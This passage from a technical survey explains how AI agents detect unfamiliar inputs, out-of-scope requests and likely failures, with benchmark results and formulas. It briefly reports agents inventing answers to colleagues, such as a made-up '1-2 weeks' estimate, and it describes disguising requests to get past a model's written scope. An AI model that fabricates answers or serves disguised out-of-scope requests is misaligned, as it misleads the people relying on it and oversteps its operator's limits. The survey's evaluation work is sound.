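One of the two measures researchers usually report is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of inside inputs, then measure the share of outside inputs that it wrongly accepts. With an FPR95 of 20%, the detector misses one exit in five. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold to catch 95% of outside inputs and report the share of inside inputs that the detector rejects. The two conventions give different numbers, so FPR95 values are comparable only between papers that use the same one.

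AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen outside input scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen inside input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\bigr) + \tfrac12 \Pr\bigl(s(x_{\text{out}}) = s(x_{\text{in}})\bigr).$$

If three inside inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two outside inputs score 3 and 7, there are six pairs of one inside and one outside input. The outside input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

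The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common outside inputs are, but neither measure does. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, of which 50 lie outside its domain, and its detector has an FPR95 of 20%. The detector raises about 48 false alarms (5% of the 950 inside tasks) and 40 correct ones (80% of the 50 outside tasks). So 46% of its roughly 88 alarms are correct, and it misses 10 outside tasks.

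If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks are outside the domain, the same detector raises about 50 false alarms and 8 correct ones, so 14% of its alarms are correct. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding one real exit takes about 22 minutes in the first case and 72 in the second. That may still be worthwhile if a missed exit would corrupt a customer database.

An operator can reduce false alarms by accepting 99% of inside tasks instead of 95%, but the detector will then miss more exits. To choose well, the operator needs to know roughly how common outside tasks are, which is hard to estimate before the agent has been in use for a while.

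### Results on different and on similar images

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a shared benchmark, divides outside images into "near" ones, which differ from the inside images only in what they show, and "far" ones, which clearly differ in style too. For example, when the inside set is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photographs of other things are near and handwritten digits are far.

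Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods in the 2023 version of the benchmark. Their AUROC figures for the three early scores, in percent, were:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |

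ImageNet-1K is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The energy score has an advantage only on images very unlike the training data, mainly with ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance does reasonably well with ten categories, but with a thousand it is barely better than guessing on images similar to the training data. No method won on every dataset, and some of the best on ImageNet were mediocre on CIFAR-10.

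The gap between near and far on ImageNet comes partly from the benchmark's design. ImageNet has so many categories that Zhang and colleagues could not easily judge which outside images were similar in content, so they grouped the image sets by how well existing detectors identified them. The near group was therefore bound to look harder. For CIFAR-10 they grouped the images by content, and the gap is only a few points for these scores.

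Newer methods do better, but images similar to the training data remain difficult. *OODD* (2025) reports that the older energy score, tested on ImageNet, has an FPR95 of 68.6% for near images and 38.4% for far ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, together with texts that stand for things outside the known categories. With ImageNet's categories as the known ones, it reaches an AUROC of 96.7% and an FPR95 of 18.2% on a set of textures. On NINCO, a hand-picked set of near images, its AUROC is 84.2% and its FPR95 is 60.9%. Some of the improvement over the 2023 figures may come from the different underlying model, and the near scores aren't directly comparable because the 2023 score averages NINCO with a second set of images.

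With CIFAR-10 as the inside set, the 2026 method perfectly separates its photographs from handwritten digits. However, its FPR95 is still 37.3% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of things.

Software agents are more likely to face the near kind of problem. For example, the control software of an industrial pump is still code, and a ticket site that shows its seats as a picture is still a web page. A detector with an FPR95 of 60% would catch only 20 of the 50 tasks outside the domain among the 1,000 above, and 30% of its alarms would be correct.

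### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might be looking for the wrong thing. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers want a monitor to catch a model's errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, they define the scope of the model as the inputs it gets right:

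$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

The inputs a model handles correctly may not be the same as the inputs that are familiar to it. A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs can therefore reject some that the model would have handled correctly, and accept familiar ones that the model gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the first difference by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. The images became steadily less like the training data, but they didn't clearly stop belonging to it at any one step. A detector that rejected every image at the first brightness increase would have caught the extra errors but discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

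To measure the second difference, the researchers simulated a perfect detector by rejecting exactly the images they knew came from outside, then counted how many of the network's errors remained. They did this in 54 scenarios, pairing each of three sets of inside images with nine kinds of outside images and testing two networks on each pairing. When the outside images showed new kinds of things, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more when the outside images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker.

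The share of errors a detector misses also depends on how common inputs from outside the domain are. Suppose again that 50 of an agent's 1,000 tasks lie outside its domain, and that the agent fails all of these and 5% of the 950 inside. A detector that perfectly separates outside tasks from inside ones would catch the 50 failures outside the domain but miss the 47 or 48 inside it, which are nearly half of the total.

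Ranking detectors by how well they recognize outside images can also mislead about how well they catch the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on both tasks and got different rankings. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training examples and rejects whatever falls outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognizing outside images. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% when the researchers left out the training examples that the network had misclassified, because those examples had stretched the boxes to cover regions where the network was unreliable.

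Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common scores do not measure unfamiliarity either. A network can be uncertain about a familiar input, such as a photograph that could show either of two dog breeds it has often seen. An input's features can also lie far from those of the training examples for reasons unrelated to where the input came from. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data don't remove these errors. Together, the two papers suggest that the softmax and energy scores measure something between unfamiliarity and likely error, and measure neither well.

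Engineers still have reason to monitor how unfamiliar inputs are. They can count a model's errors only on inputs with known correct answers, and they have few of these for conditions they did not foresee. A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may also have been lucky, and a safety engineer could reasonably reject it because nobody has evidence that the next one will be right. This argument is weaker when rejection creates risks of its own, as when it leaves a pilot without the landing system in the middle of an approach.

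### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In April 2026 Dario and colleagues compared their three kinds of monitor on a small network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They removed more than a third of the 12,212 training pictures because those pictures were outside the system's operational design domain. Even with a dataset made for the purpose, then, conditions that are familiar from the data may not be permitted.

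The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within set limits. The unfamiliarity monitor compared four properties of the picture (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) with their usual ranges in the training data. The error monitor used boxes around the network's internal features, as in Outside-the-Box. Dario and colleagues would also class the three scores described above as error monitors, because they use what the network computes, not just the input.

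The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures. The first three columns below are percentages of all the pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unfamiliarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
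| All three together | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, and they overlapped little, which Dario and colleagues see as a reason to combine them. But the combination also rejected 41% of all pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. When the unfamiliarity monitor raised an alarm, the network was hardly more likely to be wrong than on any other picture.

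These results mean that engineers can't treat an alarm from either monitor as a sign that the network has failed. They don't show that every unfamiliarity monitor would perform poorly, since Dario and colleagues deliberately chose a simple one. The domain monitor's low figure isn't a fault in itself, because that monitor isn't meant to detect the network's errors.

The team then degraded the test pictures with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. They left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged, so the domain monitor had nothing to detect. With medium defocus blur, the network failed on 42.1% of pictures, and the unfamiliarity monitor caught every failure, but only by rejecting every picture. With medium frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, the network failed on 38.6% of pictures. The unfamiliarity monitor caught less than a sixth of these failures, probably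 because frosted blur changed the four properties it measures much less than defocus blur did.

The error monitor did little better on degraded pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of the pictures, and the monitor caught failures on 4.7% of all the pictures. The monitor relies on the network's own features, which the noise also disturbed. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out plainly abnormal pictures first and using the error monitor on the rest. They conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

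### Limits on what a detector can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues prove that better algorithms and more training data cannot always solve the problem. In some settings, no algorithm trained only on inside data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every possible kind of outside data, however large its training set grows.

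An algorithm trained only on inside data cannot reliably learn to minimize detection errors when the inside and outside data overlap. Suppose a classifier knows dogs but not wolves, and half of the dog pictures and half of the wolf pictures are so blurred that nobody could tell them apart. The detector has to accept all the blurred pictures or reject them all. If wolves make up a share $\alpha$ of the pictures, accepting gives an error rate of $\alpha/2$ and rejecting gives $(1-\alpha)/2$. With 10% wolves it should accept, and with 90% wolves it should reject, for an error rate of 5% each time. However many dog pictures the algorithm sees, they give it no information about $\alpha$, and a wrong guess in either case gives an error rate of 45%.

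Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility for cases where the training data and outside data do not overlap. It applies when the detector has limited capacity in a technical sense but can accept infinitely many inputs. Roughly, however many examples the algorithm sees, it accepts some inputs unlike any of them, and outside data could be among those inputs.

The proofs also show when detection can succeed. If outside inputs are always at least some fixed distance from inside ones, an algorithm can learn to detect them under suitable conditions, which fits the good results on far images. Near images may involve overlap between inside and outside inputs, and Fang and colleagues leave open when an algorithm can learn detection in that case. A large enough network can also learn detection when the number of possible inputs is finite and inside and outside inputs do not overlap. This result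 is of little practical help, because the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, though finite, has about 7,400 digits.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the impossibility results to AUROC and again conclude that no single algorithm works everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this too pessimistic. The earlier definition requires one rate of learning that holds for every case. If the number of examples needed may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. This gives engineers a weaker guarantee, because the algorithm will succeed with enough data but nobody can say beforehand how much that is.

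These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but a detector can still work well on particular outside inputs. A manufacturer therefore has to say which kinds of outside input it tested and can't infer much about the others.

### What changes for a language model

All of these methods assume that engineers know the training data. Developers train large language models on enormous collections of web text and usually don't disclose them, so a company that builds an agent on such a model has nothing to compare a new task with. Even with full access, the comparison might not reveal much. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), where SAE means sparse autoencoder rather than SAE International, notes that training on such broad data has blurred the boundary between inputs inside and outside the training distribution.

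Some inputs still fall outside the training data. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, even the largest models remain bounded by their training data and can be confidently wrong in rare cases. Nobody outside the developer can say which cases are rare.

The scores also need adapting for language models. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that many of them assume a classifier with a fixed list of categories, while a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers can calculate a softmax probability for each token, but a low probability may only mean that several words would fit equally well. *AP-OOD* instead combines the model's internal information about all the tokens in a text, and reports better detection for models that summarize or translate. In one of its examples, a model that summarizes news articles receives a recipe.

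Researchers often use a reference set in place of the missing training data. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses one collection of school science questions as its reference set, and treats other science questions as a small shift and questions on law or medicine as a large one. The underlying model may well have been trained on a lot of legal text, so "outside" here means unlike the reference set, not necessarily unlike the training data. This is closer to what an operator needs, because the reference set can consist of tasks on which somebody has tested the agent. It also makes the problem similar to recognizing out-of-scope requests, which has its own tests.

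A company could do this for the Python agent described earlier by using a language model to compute features for each ticket from its trials, then measuring how far each new ticket lies from them. The features often consist of a thousand numbers or more, and the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed with fewer tickets than that because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The company would then have to compress the features first or use the distance to the nearest past ticket.

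Such a detector would probably flag a ticket about pump control software. It would help much less with long tasks made up of ordinary steps, where each input looks familiar and the agent fails because small errors accumulate. A separate estimate of the agent's chance of success might help there. The detector would also fail to flag the ticket for longer phone numbers, because it reads like dozens of others, even though the database change it requires is outside the agent's domain.

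## Recognizing requests outside a declared scope

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can compare a request with an agent's past tasks, but it doesn't check whether the request is part of the agent's job. That check requires a written scope, and the software has to decide whether to serve the request, refuse it, or reroute it to a person or another agent. An out-of-scope request may be in ordinary language, such as a customer's question to a billing agent about tomorrow's weather. The agent's language model was surely trained on thousands of similar sentences. The message "y u charge me 2x" is oddly written but well within the scope.

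### CLINC150

Early research on this problem studied chatbots and voice assistants that sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set now known as CLINC150. It contains 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 queries that match none of the intents. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the style is the same. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, but "Create a contact labeled mom" is not, because creating contacts isn't on the list.

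Only about 69% of the queries workers wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

Larson and colleagues compared three ways to recognize out-of-scope queries with a trained classifier. They added "out of scope" as a 151st intent, rejected queries when the most likely intent had too low a probability, or had a separate classifier first decide whether the query was in scope. With the extra intent, BERT, an early language model that they trained further on the queries, correctly classified 96.9% of in-scope queries but recognized only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. Using the probability threshold instead raised this share, the out-of-scope recall, to 52.3%. The highest out-of-scope recall in any test was 66%, from the chatbot toolkit Rasa, which classified 90.9% of in-scope queries correctly.

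One reason for the gap is that examples of an intent such as "transfer money" resemble each other, while out-of-scope queries have nothing in common except that they match no intent on the list. Increasing the out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250 raised BERT's recall with the extra intent to 59.2%.

### Language models on the same queries

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on CLINC150, giving it the list of intents but no example queries. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the full training set, including 250 out-of-scope queries. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is calculated from their published scores.

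| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Share of out-of-scope verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on examples | 96.0 | 58.1 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given the list | 89.2 | 85.6 | 84 |

RoBERTa's recall is about the same as BERT's seven years earlier. The language model recognized 275 more of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries but misclassified about 306 more of the 4,500 in-scope ones, so the two systems made nearly the same number of errors overall.

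The tie depends on how common out-of-scope queries are. They make up 18% of this test, but suppose they were 5% of a company's requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the language model would miss 7 out-of-scope ones and mishandle 103 in-scope ones, while RoBERTa would miss 21 and mishandle 38. The company should prefer the language model only if a missed out-of-scope request does at least four or five times as much harm as a mishandled in-scope one. That may well be true for an agent that moves money.

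A language model also adapts to a new scope much more easily. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first app only. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on the first app and 0% on the second, because it could not output the second app's intents. The language model, given each app's list, scored about 94% on both, but it typically took 981 milliseconds per request, while RoBERTa took 2.4. The study tested only one language model, and Rodrigues works for a voice-AI company whose customers each define their own intents, the situation that most favours a language model.

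A dialogue system can combine a trained classifier with a language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, use the classifier of a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day and pass only its uncertain cases to a language model. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) measures uncertainty by how much five trained copies of BERT disagree, and includes only the most probable intents in the language model's prompt. Both designs save time and money, but a request that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence never reaches the language model.

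### Comparing a request with examples

Scope can also be checked by measuring the distance to the nearest past example, as the Python agent's owner could do with tickets. A request counts as out of scope if its embedding, the list of numbers that a model computes for it, is far from those of all known in-scope requests. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) applied a nearest-neighbour method to CLINC150 without using any out-of-scope queries in training. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests a recent variant on CLINC150, programming questions and banking queries.

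The company can add an intent by adding examples of it, without retraining. However, a simple version tested by Rodrigues and Vas was much less accurate than the trained classifier. It handled 75.1% of all CLINC150 queries correctly, and 64.2% with only five examples per intent, compared with RoBERTa's 89.1%. Requests can also have similar wording but ask for different things, such as texting mom and creating a contact for her.

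### Judging a request against the written scope

Developers usually write the scope of a language-model agent into its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with 21 invented agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the agent's role, listed what it may and may not do, and supplied a standard reply for out-of-scope requests.

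The researchers used 3,351 factual exam questions as plain out-of-scope requests. They then had a language model disguise each question as something the agent might handle, while keeping its content. An invented example would be a customer who asks a billing agent to check an invoice total that is really an algebra exercise. These are the English results for some of the models, in percent:

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
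|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

The best models of 2025 could therefore follow a written scope quite reliably, even when someone tried to disguise the request. But the test contains few borderline cases. An exam question has little to do with a bank assistant's work, and the researchers kept an in-scope question only if all three human annotators agreed that it was in scope. The difficult cases a company faces are more likely to be ones that annotators would disagree about.

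Reminding the model of its instructions can help. After each request, Lei and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised requests and still accepted 98.3% of in-scope ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of disguised requests rose from 37% to 94%, but acceptance of in-scope requests fell from 97% to 57%. A company would have to test such a reminder on its own model before relying on it.

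A single mistake can also affect the rest of a conversation. When Llama-3.3 was acting as a human-resources assistant, its refusal rate for plain out-of-scope requests fell from 99.6% to 53% after it had answered one disguised request. A checker that judged every request in isolation could avoid this, but it couldn't interpret a follow-up such as "now do the same for April".

### One request to a billing agent

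Suppose a customer writes to a billing agent: "You charged me twice for March. Please refund one payment and cancel the extra subscription." Whether this request is in scope depends on how the company worded the scope.

| Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Help customers with billing." | Probably serve both parts, since cancelling would stop future charges |
| "Answer questions about invoices and payments." | Explain the two charges, but refuse the refund and the cancellation |
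| "Refund duplicate charges of up to $50. Send requests to cancel a subscription to the accounts team." | Refund the charge if it is $50 or less, and reroute the cancellation |

The request is identical each time, so a detector of unfamiliar text could not produce these different verdicts. The first scope leaves the model to interpret whether the cancellation is covered, and that interpretation may change when the company changes models. The third scope is much clearer, but the agent has to split the request into two parts and look up the amount before it can judge whether the refund is covered.

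A company can test the wording of an agent's scope before deployment by giving several employees the scope and a few dozen borderline requests, and asking each to choose between serving, refusing and rerouting. If they disagree about cancellations, for example, the scope needs another sentence about them, and the company should settle the right answer before testing a model on those requests.

### Reading the model's internal activity

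A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can look for signs of an out-of-scope request in the layers' computations. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, a May 2026 preprint by Shaheen and Mendelson, describes a way to do this using only examples of in-scope text.

At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one. The entries in the longer list, about 16,000 here, are called features, and only a few are active at a time. People can often label the features. For example, one in the preprint represents terms related to business acquisitions and financial transactions.

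The method averages the features over all the tokens of a text, discards those that are active in too many kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer. It then counts which features tend to follow each other from one layer to the next. For each pair of neighbouring layers, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of in-scope texts in which feature $i$ is active at the first layer and feature $j$ at the second. The estimated probability that $j$ follows $i$ is then

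$$q_{ij} = \frac{\alpha + n_{ij}}{\alpha D + \sum_{k} n_{ik}} .$$

The sum runs over all $D$ features, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the probability of an unseen transition above zero. A text's score is the average of $-\log q_{ij}$ over all its transitions, so a text with many unusual transitions gets a high score.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $D = 16{,}000$, and the counts $n_{ik}$ add up to 1,840. A transition that occurred in 100 in-scope texts has a probability of about $100/2{,}000 = 0.05$ and contributes 3.0 to the average. One that never occurred has a probability of $0.01/2{,}000$ and contributes 12.2.

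Shaheen and Mendelson tested the method on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Their baseline, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a copy trained further on in-scope text. The smaller model had these AUROC scores, in percent, where 50 is guessing:

| In-scope text | Out-of-scope text | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
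| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 91.7 | 99.8 |
| News on one topic (average of four topics) | News on the other three | 92.0 | 76.5 |
| Five kinds of voice command | Two other kinds | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| CLINC150's 150 intents | CLINC150's out-of-scope queries | 73.9 | 86.6 |

Feature transitions were clearly better only on news topics. With the larger model, the CLINC150 score rose to 83.6, slightly below the baseline's 84.9, while the scores for news and voice commands fell.

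The two researchers think CLINC150 is difficult because its intents are more specific than the features, so different intents activate many of the same features. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose scope allows refunds but not cancellations, since both requests involve a customer's subscription and payments.

Some of the method's errors on news are debatable. When business news was in scope, the science and technology articles it accepted most confidently were mainly about company results, such as Intel's higher profits. An editor could easily have filed these under business.

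The method learns the scope from examples and doesn't use the written text. If the billing company lowers its refund limit from $50 to $30, the topics of in-scope requests stay the same, so the detector will probably miss the change. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that use a closed model over the internet usually don't have.

### Questions that arise during a conversation

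An agent may also receive an out-of-scope question from someone it contacts while doing a permitted task. In one simulated office, an agent had to ask the chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. She asked how long they would be offline. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no information about the duration but replied that it "should take about 1-2 weeks".

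Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of failure in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They recorded agents messaging simulated colleagues and inserted replies with relevant questions that the agent could not answer. They stopped each recording there and asked different models for the next action. Another language model judged whether the action acknowledged the missing information or was a hallucination, which here includes inventing an answer and ignoring the question.

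GPT-4o hallucinated in 32% of these situations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 33%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 37% and Llama-3.3 (70B) in 50%. Across all the benchmark's categories, the judge's labels matched human labels only 76% of the time, so the small differences between models may not mean much. The judge gave partial credit to agents that set out to search for the answer, but freezing the situation makes it impossible to tell what would have happened next.

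Here, "out of scope" questions are those the agent lacks the knowledge to answer, not those its owner forbids it to answer. A written scope that permits messages to colleagues would cover the whole conversation. The agent can still refer the question to someone else. In one case, when a colleague asked which department had organized a meeting, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the person who had assigned the task, while DeepSeek's chat model answered "Engineering" without asking.

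### When no available tool fits

An agent's list of tools also limits what it can do, so researchers test whether models notice when none of the tools fits. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models use tools, has an irrelevance category for this. The model receives a question and tools that cannot answer it, and passes if it calls none of them. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) criticizes this test for being too easy, because the tools often have nothing to do with the question, and for ignoring what the model does after declining to call a tool.

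Their own test uses closer mismatches, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records. A language model wrote most of the questions by altering ones from the leaderboard. Some questions can't be answered with any available tool, while others leave out information that the right tool needs. The model under test can call a tool, ask for more information, say that it can't help, or answer directly. Answering directly is always wrong because every question requires a tool.

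| Model | Correct on When2Call | Called a tool when it had none | Correct on the leaderboard's irrelevance category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 26% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 22% | 35.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on When2Call but far lower on the irrelevance category, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Ross and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scores on the irrelevance category were beginning to reach their ceiling. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 versions and may well do better on When2Call too.

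Training helps, but it can make a model too cautious. When the researchers added their examples to the ordinary training of a small model, its accuracy when a tool was needed fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. A second method, which trained a somewhat larger model to prefer the right response over a wrong one, raised the When2Call score from 49.1% to 70% without reducing accuracy when a tool was needed.

An agent can't carry out a request without the necessary tool, but some requests that its tools can handle are still outside its scope. For example, a billing agent's refund tool may allow a $500 refund when the scope only covers refunds up to $50. The company therefore has to check the amount against the scope or build the limit into the tool.

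### What the wording of a request leaves out

Scope checks are mostly based on the user's wording, but whether an agent can handle a task often depends on where it has to carry it out. A customer might write "Buy two seats for Saturday's concert" whether the shopping agent will have to use an ordinary site or a ticket site that shows its seating plan as a picture. A check based only on that sentence must give the same result for both sites.

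The billing agent has a similar problem. The third scope allows it to refund a duplicate charge of $40. When it opens the account, it might find that the customer has two subscriptions, one for a colleague, and that both charges are correct. The refund is then outside the scope, even though the request describes a duplicate charge.

The company can repeat the scope check with the account details once the agent has retrieved them, just as the company with the Python agent has to check each proposed change. The repeated check would catch the second subscription only if the agent looks for it. If the agent searches for two payments of the same amount, finds them, and stops there, the check will approve the refund.

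## Whether a language model can tell which tasks it will fail

A request can be within an agent's scope and still be too hard for it. For example, a ticket about ordinary Python code may involve a timing bug that the agent has little chance of finding, and neither a scope check nor a detector of unfamiliar inputs will flag it. The operator therefore needs an estimate of the agent's chance of success, which is easiest to get from the model itself.

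### Ranking and calibration

An agent's estimates of its chance of success can be useful because they rank tasks correctly, with higher estimates for tasks it will complete than for tasks it will fail. They can also be calibrated, which means, for example, that the agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. An agent may rank tasks well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

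Suppose an agent forecasts its success on ten tickets and then attempts them all. The table lists the tickets from most to least confident.

| Stated confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | success | 10% | 0% |
| 96% | success | 20% | 0% |
| 94% | success | 30% | 0% |
| 92% | failure | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | success | 50% | 20% |
| 78% | failure | 60% | 33% |
| 76% | success | 70% | 29% |
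| 74% | failure | 80% | 38% |
| 72% | failure | 90% | 44% |
| 70% | failure | 100% | 50% |

The last two columns give the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of tickets the agent attempts, taking those it is most confident about first, and risk is the share of attempted tickets that it fails. If the operator gives it only the five tickets it is most confident about, it fails 20% of them, compared with 50% of the full set. The AUROC is 88% because the agent is more confident about the success in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one success and one failure.

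The stated percentages are nevertheless far too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting the forecasts into bins and averaging the gap between confidence and success in each bin, weighted by the number of tasks $n_m$ it contains:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\bigr| .$$

If the top five tickets go in one bin and the bottom five in another, the gaps are $|0.8-0.94| = 0.14$ and $|0.2-0.74| = 0.54$, and the ECE is their average, 0.34. If each ticket had its own bin, the ECE would be 0.43. Lin, Lan and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better.

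They also point out that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless. An agent that gave 50% to all ten tickets would have an ECE of zero, but the operator could not use its forecasts to choose between tickets. Its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), would be 0.25. The agent in the table scores 0.31, which is worse. An operator who looked only at these two measures would pick the less useful agent.

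### Where a confidence can come from

Asking the model for a percentage chance of success costs very little and works even when the operator has no access to the model's internals. A careful answer costs more because the model has to inspect the code first. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reviewing a finished change cost $0.23 per task, or $0.52 when the model was told to look for bugs. The main weakness of this method is that models usually overestimate the chance of success.

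Another method is to run the same task several times and count how often the results agree. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) does this with five sampled answers to each medical question. Five attempts at a long ticket cost five times as much as one, and an operator can't safely repeat a task that sends emails or changes live data. Two code changes are also harder to check for equivalence than two short answers. And if the model misreads the ticket the same way every time, all five results will agree and be wrong.

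A probe is a small statistical model that predicts success from a language model's internal activity. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, averaged this activity over an agent's actions and trained a probe on runs with known outcomes. They used three small open models on shell, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. The probe's AUROC ranged from 65% to 84%. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, it beat a predictor that used only the probabilities of the run's output tokens. The probe takes almost no extra computation, but it needs labelled runs and a model whose internals the operator can read. Because this version averages over the whole run, it can't predict failure before the run begins.

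The same comparison shows that confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank tasks poorly. A simple correction of token probabilities gave the lowest calibration error, 0.002, on one model's Python tasks, but its AUROC was 52%, barely better than guessing.

The operator can also train a separate predictor on the visible record of past runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which introduced the token-probability predictor in that comparison, notes that collecting such runs is slow and expensive. An operator could train on other agents' runs instead, but the predictor may then misjudge the new agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested this on 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 coding tasks, holding out each model in turn and training on the other nine. The predictor did not fail broadly, but it was persistently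 overconfident in two cases. Its confidence was about 14 percentage points too high when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini, and about 11 points too high when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Results on a second benchmark neither confirmed nor ruled out these errors.

### Knowing when not to answer

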